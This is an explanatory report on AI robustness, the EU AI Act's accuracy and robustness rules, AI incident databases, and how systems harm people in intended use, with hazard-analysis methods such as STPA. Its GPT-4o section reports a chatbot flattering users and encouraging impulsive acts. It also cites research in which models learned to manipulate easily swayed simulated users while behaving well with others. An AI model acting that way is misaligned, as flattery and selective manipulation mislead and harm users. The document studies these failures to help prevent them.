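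The definition matters because different errors hurt different people. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that picks out safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. For the filter, they would favour precision, the share of selected videos that are safe, even if the filter leaves out many harmless ones. For the shoplifting system, a shop might favour recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, and accept false alerts. But those alerts can lead guards to stop innocent customers. Which error is worse depends partly on whose interests count, and a team can't settle that from the test results.

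A single accuracy figure can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose a system makes one decision about each of 10,000 people and is right 98% of the time, which leaves 200 errors. If it is right only 80% of the time for a group of 500 of those people, that group bears 100 of the errors.

| | People | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 98.9% | 100 |
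| Total | 10,000 | 98% | 200 |

The group makes up 5% of the people but accounts for half of the errors, so its members are 19 times as likely to be judged wrongly as people outside it. The provider can still truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. But if the errors are wrongful refusals of benefits and the group consists of disabled applicants, the system falls well short of giving vulnerable people the greater attention that the expert group wanted.

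Engineers can address uneven accuracy by measuring it separately for each group, then collecting more data or changing the system where it does badly. This is difficult because the team has to know which groups to look for and may not have recorded who belongs to them. Small groups also give weak evidence. If the test data included only 20 members of a group and the system got four of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

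### Reliability and reproducibility

A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, which guards against harm when conditions change, such as in a new hospital or a different season. A reproducible system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. This helps investigators find out why a harm happened, as they will struggle to fix a failure they can't recreate.

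The list includes questions about whether the team has a strategy for checking that the system still meets its goals, has tested which conditions affect the results, and has documented where the system fails. Engineers test the system on data from places not covered by its training data, record every version of the software and data, and monitor the system after release. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so engineers run the same test many times and report how often each failure occurs.

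Changed conditions have their own formula. Distributional robustness concerns the worst average loss when the whole body of data shifts:

> distributional loss = max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of [ average over (x, y) from Q of L(f(x), y) ]

Q is the data the system might receive instead of P, D measures how far apart the two are, and ρ (rho) is the largest shift the engineer allows for. The maximum is now outside the average. This formula covers changes in the mix of cases, rather than an attacker's separate changes to each input as in the adversarial formula.

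Suppose the system in the table moves to a town where the group makes up half of the population. With the same software and the same accuracy for each group, it will make about 1,050 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 200. The worst possible mix would be a town made up entirely of the group, where the error rate would be 20%. For shifts of this kind, the only way to improve the worst case is to improve accuracy for the people the system serves worst, which a concern for fairness would also lead designers to do.

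The formula protects only against the shifts that someone has included in it. If a team varies the mix of drivers and the time of day but not the weather, it won't learn how the system performs on icy roads.

### The four components in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act turns most of this into duties for providers of high-risk systems. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The cybersecurity requirements include resilience to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't mention reproducibility, though the requirement for consistency partly overlaps with it.

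Fallback plans are part of robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, and providers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Under the AI Act's *Recital 75*, such a plan might safely interrupt the system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside preset limits. AESIA reads this to mean that a system must be ready for a controlled stop wherever its robustness cannot be adequately guaranteed. After the Cruise crash, a regulator would want to know what makes an interruption safe, because the manoeuvre the car used to interrupt its journey caused the second injury.

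Article 15 also covers feedback loops, which the assessment list's robustness questions do not. A feedback loop arises when a system keeps learning after release and its own biased outputs shape the data it learns from. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of break-ins, but by chance last year's records show 55 in one and 45 in the other. A system that allocates police patrols in proportion to the records will send 55% of them to the first. If officers record only what they see, next year's records will again show about 55% there, even though the true numbers are equal. If the system sends extra patrols to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded break-ins, the gap will grow. Article 15 requires providers to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible. One way is to send some patrols at random, so that part of the data does not depend on the system's earlier outputs.

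### An undefined term and an unfinished standard

The Act never defines "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording of Article 15 with machine learning research and finds that their terms differ. Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 deals with attacks mainly under cybersecurity, so a provider who follows the researchers' usage could test for the wrong thing under each heading. Nolte and colleagues want the technical standards, the Commission's guidelines and future benchmarks to settle what the terms mean and how to measure them.

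Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general definition of robustness would be enough. They quote a technical report on neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. In their view, the word means little until someone specifies what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what").

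Two medical systems show why it matters which kind of robustness was tested. Both use the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Either team could call its system robust, but a hospital could not learn from the results how well the cancer system handles new patients or how well the tuberculosis system withstands an attack.

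They propose building standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and more specific ones would list the likely disturbances in each field, with their causes and suggested countermeasures. The European standards bodies would also keep a public collection of good practices and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods as the technology changes. This approach would make it harder for a provider to choose only the tests its system is sure to pass. However, it would also require many more documents, and the standards process is already far behind schedule.

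The delay matters because standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. A high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. This was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. When the briefing was last updated, on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

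The standard on robustness is further from completion than it was. In December 2025, AESIA told companies to expect a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as the main reference for testing both. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards body's project page, shows a draft with that title open for comment until 6 January 2026. But in July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness.

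Robustness now seems to have its own document. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a Part 5, "Robustness". DIN lists the same start date for a Part 4, "Accuracy". DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, but its summary describes transparency. A provider who followed AESIA's advice and ordered prEN 18229-2 today could easily get the wrong document.

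Work on the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is further along. Its draft standard went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a standards catalogue entry. For neural networks, an ISO/IEC draft describes how to assess robustness with statistical methods, but providers would still have to decide which disturbances to test.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. Tamponi and colleagues complain that copyright prevents free access even to finished standards, so researchers often use other definitions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a November 2026 request for the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made.

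### Systems that do not work

Robustness tests usually assume that a system performs well under ordinary conditions and check whether it will keep doing so. Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that this assumption is often false. They argue that people debating AI ethics tend to assume a product does what its maker claims and then ask whether its use is fair or wise, though many harms occur simply because the product does not work.

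Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It falsely accused people in more than 20,000 cases, and some of them went bankrupt. A debate about how to balance fraud prevention against privacy would not have addressed the main problem, which was that the system hardly detected fraud at all.

Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four kinds. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others are badly engineered, or fail after release when they are attacked or used in unfamiliar conditions. In the remaining cases, the seller has exaggerated or invented what the product can do. Most of the tests described above address failures after release. They would be of little use against a system meant to recognise criminals by their faces, which could pass by giving the same worthless answer in every light and from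 every angle.

For this reason, Raji and colleagues want regulators to make companies show that a product works before anyone discusses its benefits, and they suggest that consumer protection and product liability law could help. The group's accuracy questions would catch some of these failures if a team answered them honestly, though a company that exaggerates in its advertising may well exaggerate in its answers too. However, Raji and colleagues drew on reported incidents, which can show that broken products cause a good deal of known harm but not what share of all products are broken. Their argument also doesn't apply to the location-sharing feature, which is dangerous because it works well.

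The navigation app in the icy lane example also works well, and it would still choose the lane if its developers met every requirement of the four components. All three formulas take the loss L as given, and here L counts minutes but not injuries. The developers could reduce the average, adversarial and distributional losses to zero without making the app any less likely to choose the lane.

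## How can an AI system cause harm when it is used as intended?

An AI system can do exactly what its designers specified and still harm people. The designers may have given it the wrong target, overlooked a situation it would encounter, or trained it on a signal that rewards harmful behaviour. The icy lane example is invented, but real cases are not hard to find. Nobody knows how common they are, because databases of AI harms rarely separate them from breakdowns and deliberate abuse.

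### What incident records show

Researchers usually start with public databases of AI incidents, events in which an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm. People review the entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories automatically.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, identified 499 incidents in the first two databases that involved generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement. For each incident they recorded who suffered, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. Where a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot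 persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the case as if that had been the wrong decision.

| Stage at which something went wrong | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% |
| Design | 112 | 22% |
| Release | 9 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several causes. For instance, when a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented, the causes are the chatbot's error and the lawyer's failure to check the cases.

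"Use" is the largest category, but it covers very different kinds of incidents. In 198 incidents, about 40% of the total, somebody used the system maliciously, often to make a deepfake (a fake image or recording of a real person). These are the only cases in which the harm was clearly intended. In another 80, someone used AI where other people expected human work or did not want AI. In 23, a user relied on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output.

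Most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the system. Violations of autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common kind of harm, and in all but one case they fell on someone other than the user. Several magazines closed their online submission portals after a flood of poor machine-written stories. The writing tools had done what their users asked, but the harm fell on the editors, as it had on the residents of the village where the navigation app sent its traffic. Made-up information was the exception, since it most often harmed users.

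Velázquez and colleagues (2024) had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and reached nearly the opposite result. According to Li and colleagues, that analysis found that most harm was not malicious and that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. The way the reports were classified may also matter, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models, while Li and colleagues read the reports themselves.

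*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count, merging all three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model coded every incident and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. It put 43% of the incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under system safety, failures and limitations. The remaining 44% or so fall under headings such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation, where a system may or may not have been working as designed. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80% in 2024, which seriously harmed the outlets but need not have involved a malfunction.

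Allmendinger and colleagues also had the model label each incident as within the system's intended purpose, as misuse, or as unclear. They report no totals for this label in their paper, though their released dataset includes it. Even the totals would not show how often systems that work correctly cause harm, because "within purpose" includes harm from a system's errors as well as from its design. A driverless car that hits a wall because of a software fault would get the same label as the navigation app in the icy lane example.

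Company reports are also incomplete. Of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with filings to the US securities regulator, half involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or after the event.

Counts by intent need similar care. The AI Incident Database publishes automatic classifications of 988 incidents, of which 560 (57%) are unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional and 12 neither. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify reports from the same database, finds that about half are intentional. Both use a scheme in which a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, even the lending app with the tidied screen might count as intentional harm if its designers had expected the missed payments.

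### How press coverage skews the counts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that two of the three databases take their incidents from news articles. Those two can therefore only include what somebody has made public. A faked video of a politician makes headlines, but scheduling software that gives thousands of workers slightly worse hours probably doesn't, and the workers may never learn that software was responsible.

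Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database and sorted them into six groups by how the harm came about. The three intentional groups are systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on systems. The three unintentional groups are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is a consequence of using a system in a particular setting. Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents integration harm because it is less spectacular than misuse. She also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, since outsiders seldom know what developers were thinking.

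Allmendinger and colleagues also note that press coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. Li and colleagues write that both of their databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, is unlikely to appear. Faults that a company finds in its own testing may stay private. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), some entries combine several related events into one story, so the unit of counting varies.

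Misuse is either three times as common as system failure or about a quarter as common, depending on which incidents someone counts. Among the 9,001 merged incidents, 43% are misuse and 13% are system failures. System failures make up 26% of the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database has classified. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 30% are system failures and 8% are misuse, in large part because reports of scams and deepfakes often name no company behind the system.

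These records are good evidence that harm occurs in normal use, but not of how often it occurs. Cases investigated in detail are more useful for learning how harm happens.

### A wrong target: predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

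The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict what the patient's care would cost in the next. It did not use the patient's race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Cost is an imperfect stand-in for need because it depends on how much care people receive as well as how sick they are. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust between Black patients and their doctors. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of care next year and the other $8,200. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will put the second patient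 lower, even if it predicts both figures perfectly, and so give less help to the patient who already receives less care.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results than White patients with the same score, including for diabetes and high blood pressure. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

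Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so a test of how accurately the software predicted costs would have found little wrong. To check whether the choice of target was the cause, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the patients in its top 3% |
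|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The software's maker then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

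The new target, a count of known conditions, can also underestimate need, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. And the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help most. Cost was convenient partly because insurers already record it, while every replacement takes more work to define and measure.

Whether the software harmed the patients it passed over depends on the comparison, as it does for the two drugs with equal recovery rates. Without any programme, those patients would have received no extra help either. Compared with a programme that selected people by illness, they lost help they should have had. The second comparison seems fairer, because the hospital's stated aim was to help patients with the greatest needs. The 2019 principle also covers systems that make existing harm worse, and this software made patients less likely to get extra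 help if they had received less care in the past.

Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum replied that the cost model was only one of many factors meant to guide the choice of patients, along with the doctor's judgement. But at the hospital in the study, the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

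A 2024 rule from the US health department bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It also requires health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the study did not use race as an input. A hospital could therefore search properly and miss a tool with the same problem, although the general ban would still apply.

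### A situation the design did not handle: stopped school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have driven past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. In most traffic situations in the United States, drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. The cars were being used as intended, since a taxi regularly encounters school buses.

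The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after seeing a video from Atlanta in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, noting that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

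Using cameras on its school buses, Austin's school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing the buses between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district said five of the cases happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the times when children travel to and from school, but Waymo continued.

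In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated. The company said nobody had been injured and pointed to its record of far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. But the district reported more cases after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation, citing more than 20 incidents in Austin.

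The counts leave out how many buses Waymo's cars stopped for correctly, so they do not show whether the cars do worse than people, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's general safety record does not show this either, because it is an average over mostly ordinary miles. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be more dangerous near a school bus, where a child may step out from behind the bus.

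A gap in Waymo's software affects every car that runs the same version, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses makes that mistake alone. In principle, the company can also correct all its cars overnight. In Austin, however, the first corrections did not solve the problem, probably because cars encounter stopped school buses in many different situations. The bus may be across a junction, half hidden by a lorry, or just starting to put out its sign as the car draws level.

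Of the cases described here, this one is closest to an ordinary malfunction, because Waymo wanted its cars to stop for the bus and they did not. But the company attributed the recall to its software, not a broken part, and the cars could drive normally before and after they passed the bus.

### A training signal that rewards flattery: the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two accounts of what happened. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about the company's own decisions.

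OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them.

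OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple version shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Let w be the weight that the developers give to user feedback:

> reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average and w is the weight on user feedback, the honest reply scores higher when w is zero (0.8 to 0.6) and when w is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66). Once w passes one third, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed and nobody has asked for a sycophantic model.

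OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot test it without access to the training data.

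Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial comparing the new version with the old one seemed to like the new one. Some of the expert testers who held conversations with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI had no evaluation for release decisions that measured sycophancy. It released the new version because the evaluation and trial results were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

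The user trial could not have served as an independent check because it had the same flaw as the training. If people prefer flattery, they will reward it with a thumbs-up during training and a favourable verdict in a trial, so ratings in both would have improved as the flattery got worse.

OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company had realised that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such behaviour is much more serious than annoying praise, especially for somebody in a mental-health crisis. Later lawsuits over chatbots raise similar concerns.

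OpenAI said that it should have paid more attention to its testers and should have tested for sycophancy. It also said that it had not fully recognised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Giving such advice was always within the broad intended purpose of a general chatbot, but flattery could do more harm once more people were asking for it. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

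Researchers already knew about the general risk. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and traced part of it to the human judgements used in training. People sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them over a correct one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A trial that averages over all users would easily miss this behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not what ChatGPT did.

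Later research suggests that the problem persisted after the rollback. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured participants' stated intentions soon after the conversation, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

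Sycophancy is awkward for a company to fix because a customer who gets bad but flattering advice may come back for more, whereas one who gets a wrong train time will complain. If the advice is about a quarrel, the other person involved also bears part of the harm but can't rate the response.

### What had failed, and would more robustness have helped?

| Case | What was wrong | Who could have known | Would more robustness have helped? |
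|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | The software predicted cost, while the hospital wanted to find need | The maker, which chose the target, and hospitals that compared scores with health records | No, because it already predicted cost well for both groups |
| Waymo and school buses | The software did not handle every scene with a stopped bus | Waymo, which knew the law and could test for it, and then the school district from its cameras | Yes, if the tests had covered the right scenes |
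| GPT-4o update | The combined reward favoured agreeable answers | OpenAI, from published research and its testers' doubts | Very little, unless a test measured sycophancy |

Robustness helps most where the designers intended the right behaviour but the system fell short of it, as Waymo's cars did. Tests with more kinds of road, more viewing angles and more moments in a bus's stopping sequence should reduce how often the cars fail to stop for the bus, but someone has to think to include those scenes.

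Greater robustness could have made the health-care algorithm more harmful. A version that predicted cost more reliably, in more hospitals and despite errors in the data, would have passed over the same patients more consistently. In the robustness formulas, the loss L measured errors in dollars and did not count errors in judging who was ill. The GPT-4o update is similar, although its developers had a signal that discouraged flattery and then weakened it. Protection against attackers or unusual inputs would not have restored that signal, because the flattery occurred when ordinary users asked ordinary questions.

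The organisations also differed in what they could have known. The health-care maker could see without new research that its system predicted cost, since it was specified to do so, but it needed to ask whether cost meant the same thing for all patients. A structured search for hazards before release might have prompted that question. Waymo could not have listed every arrangement of bus, road and car, but after the first reports from Austin it knew that its cars were missing some of them. OpenAI's own testers had given it a warning, but the warning did not identify the problem.

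How people should judge a harm depends partly on whether it could have been foreseen. The health-care software's effect on Black patients was probably unforeseen at first. After a prominent study described the problem in October 2019, any further harm of that kind was a foreseeable side effect of a hospital's choice to keep using predicted cost in the same way. Waymo kept its cars on the road in Austin during school hours after the school district had reported repeated violations. OpenAI acted faster and withdrew its update within days, but it was also the only one whose own experts had raised doubts about the specific product before its release.

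## How can designers foresee harm before release?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards before release. A company that waits for accident reports instead learns about a hazard only after people have been hurt. Engineers have used hazard analysis techniques since the 1950s, but many of the older ones are designed to find parts that break. They are poorly suited to harms that occur while every part works, such as when a navigation app sends a driver down an icy lane.

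### Why a list of broken parts is not enough

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the best-known older methods. Engineers list a system's components, the ways each one could fail, and how each failure would affect the whole system. They then estimate how often each failure happens and deal first with the most frequent and most serious ones. For the navigation app, the list might include a lost satellite signal, an outdated map and a crashed server. It would not include icy roads, because the component that ranks routes by time still works as designed when roads are icy.

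Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) traces the gap to the assumptions behind such methods. Analysts who study components separately assume that each one behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and that failures are independent and random enough to have a probability. One counterexample in the handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to detect the ground. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The sensors, software and engines all did what their designers had specified, but the software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

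In a less serious example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, its motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived.

Assuming that failures are independent can also make risk estimates badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to malfunction and vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system for clearing the smoke. Suppose that system fails once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying the two figures gives smoke in the cabin once in 10 billion hours. But the battery fault also cut power to the smoke system, so the system would fail every time it was needed, and the correct figure was once in 10 million hours. Even that estimate was too optimistic, since two batteries malfunctioned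 within two weeks in 2013.

These methods suit hardware better than software. A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a design mistake in software is present in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. For this reason, Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and similar hardware techniques do not suit AI. She also criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what they intended. In safety engineering, the analysis must include harm caused by pursuing the intended goal, such as getting drivers home by the fastest route.

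Designers should still use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how parts that wear out, such as a driverless car's brakes and cameras, can fail, but this analysis is not enough on its own.

### ISO 21448: hazards without faults

Carmakers met this problem early, because a car with automatic braking can cause a crash without any fault in it. They already had a standard for faults, ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization added a second one, ISO 21448, in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022). It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from what the standard calls functional insufficiencies. These come in two forms:

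- The specification may be insufficient. For example, nobody wrote down what the car should do when a traffic officer waves it through a red light.
- The performance may be insufficient. The specification requires the car to detect pedestrians, but its camera cannot pick them out against a low sun.

An insufficiency does no harm until something in the surroundings triggers it. The low sun is a triggering condition, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines as a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a reaction that may lead to a hazardous event. These terms also fit the icy lane, although the standard doesn't cover phone apps. The app's specification was insufficient because it ranked routes by time alone, and the first frost was the triggering condition.

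The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For an automatic braking system, the areas might look like this.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | Scenes nobody has considered, in which the car would brake correctly | Scenes nobody has considered, in which it would not |

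Engineers begin by specifying the function, identifying its hazards and setting criteria for how much risk may remain. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates, have it hand control to a person, or make misuse harder. They repeat the analysis after each change.

Known and unknown hazards need different evidence. For a known hazard, such as low sun, engineers can recreate the conditions in a test and see whether the car brakes. For unknown hazards, they can only expose the car to varied conditions and estimate how often something new goes wrong. ASAM describes the aim as making it sufficiently unlikely that the car will encounter further unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers can give an example of an unknown hazard only after it has been discovered. Waymo may have discovered one when one of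 its cars met a school bus partly blocking a driveway.

The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so it is narrower than the 2019 principle, which includes protection against malicious use. Triggering conditions also work less well for describing harm that builds up steadily. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need had an insufficient specification, but no single event triggered the harm, which occurred every time a hospital used it to rank patients. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

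### STPA, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and how that control could be inadequate even if nothing breaks. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), the causes the method can reveal include human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

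Suppose a pharmacy chain plans a chatbot to tell the public how much of an over-the-counter medicine to take. A user asks about ibuprofen for a sore back. She has chronic kidney disease, which ibuprofen can make worse, but she doesn't mention it. The chatbot gives her the ordinary adult dose.

The first step is to identify losses and hazards. The analysts start by listing the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, which here might be a user's injury or death, an illness that gets worse without treatment, and the exposure of private health details. The handbook advises keeping components and causes off this list, and Eclipse reprints that advice on its website. Starting from a cause such as "the chatbot invents a dose" would draw attention away from doses that are correct for most people but dangerous for some.

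A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. The main hazard here is the chatbot recommending a dose that is unsafe for the person taking it. The user's kidney disease is part of the surroundings and designers cannot remove it, so it is not a hazard in this sense. Designers reverse each hazard to get a first, very general constraint. Here, the chatbot must not recommend a dose that is unsafe for the person taking it.

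**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts next map who controls what, and what each controller finds out about the results.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the budget and decide which medicines to cover | Usage figures and complaints |
| Product team | Writes the chatbot's instructions, updates it and can switch it off | Test results, user ratings and pharmacists' reports |
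| Chatbot | Asks questions, states a dose or refers the user to a pharmacist | Whatever the user types |
| User | Takes the medicine | How she feels afterwards |

The map shows that user feedback could miss this harm. Early kidney damage often causes no symptoms, so the user may notice nothing and give the chatbot a good rating. Neither the chatbot nor the product team receives any information about her kidneys.

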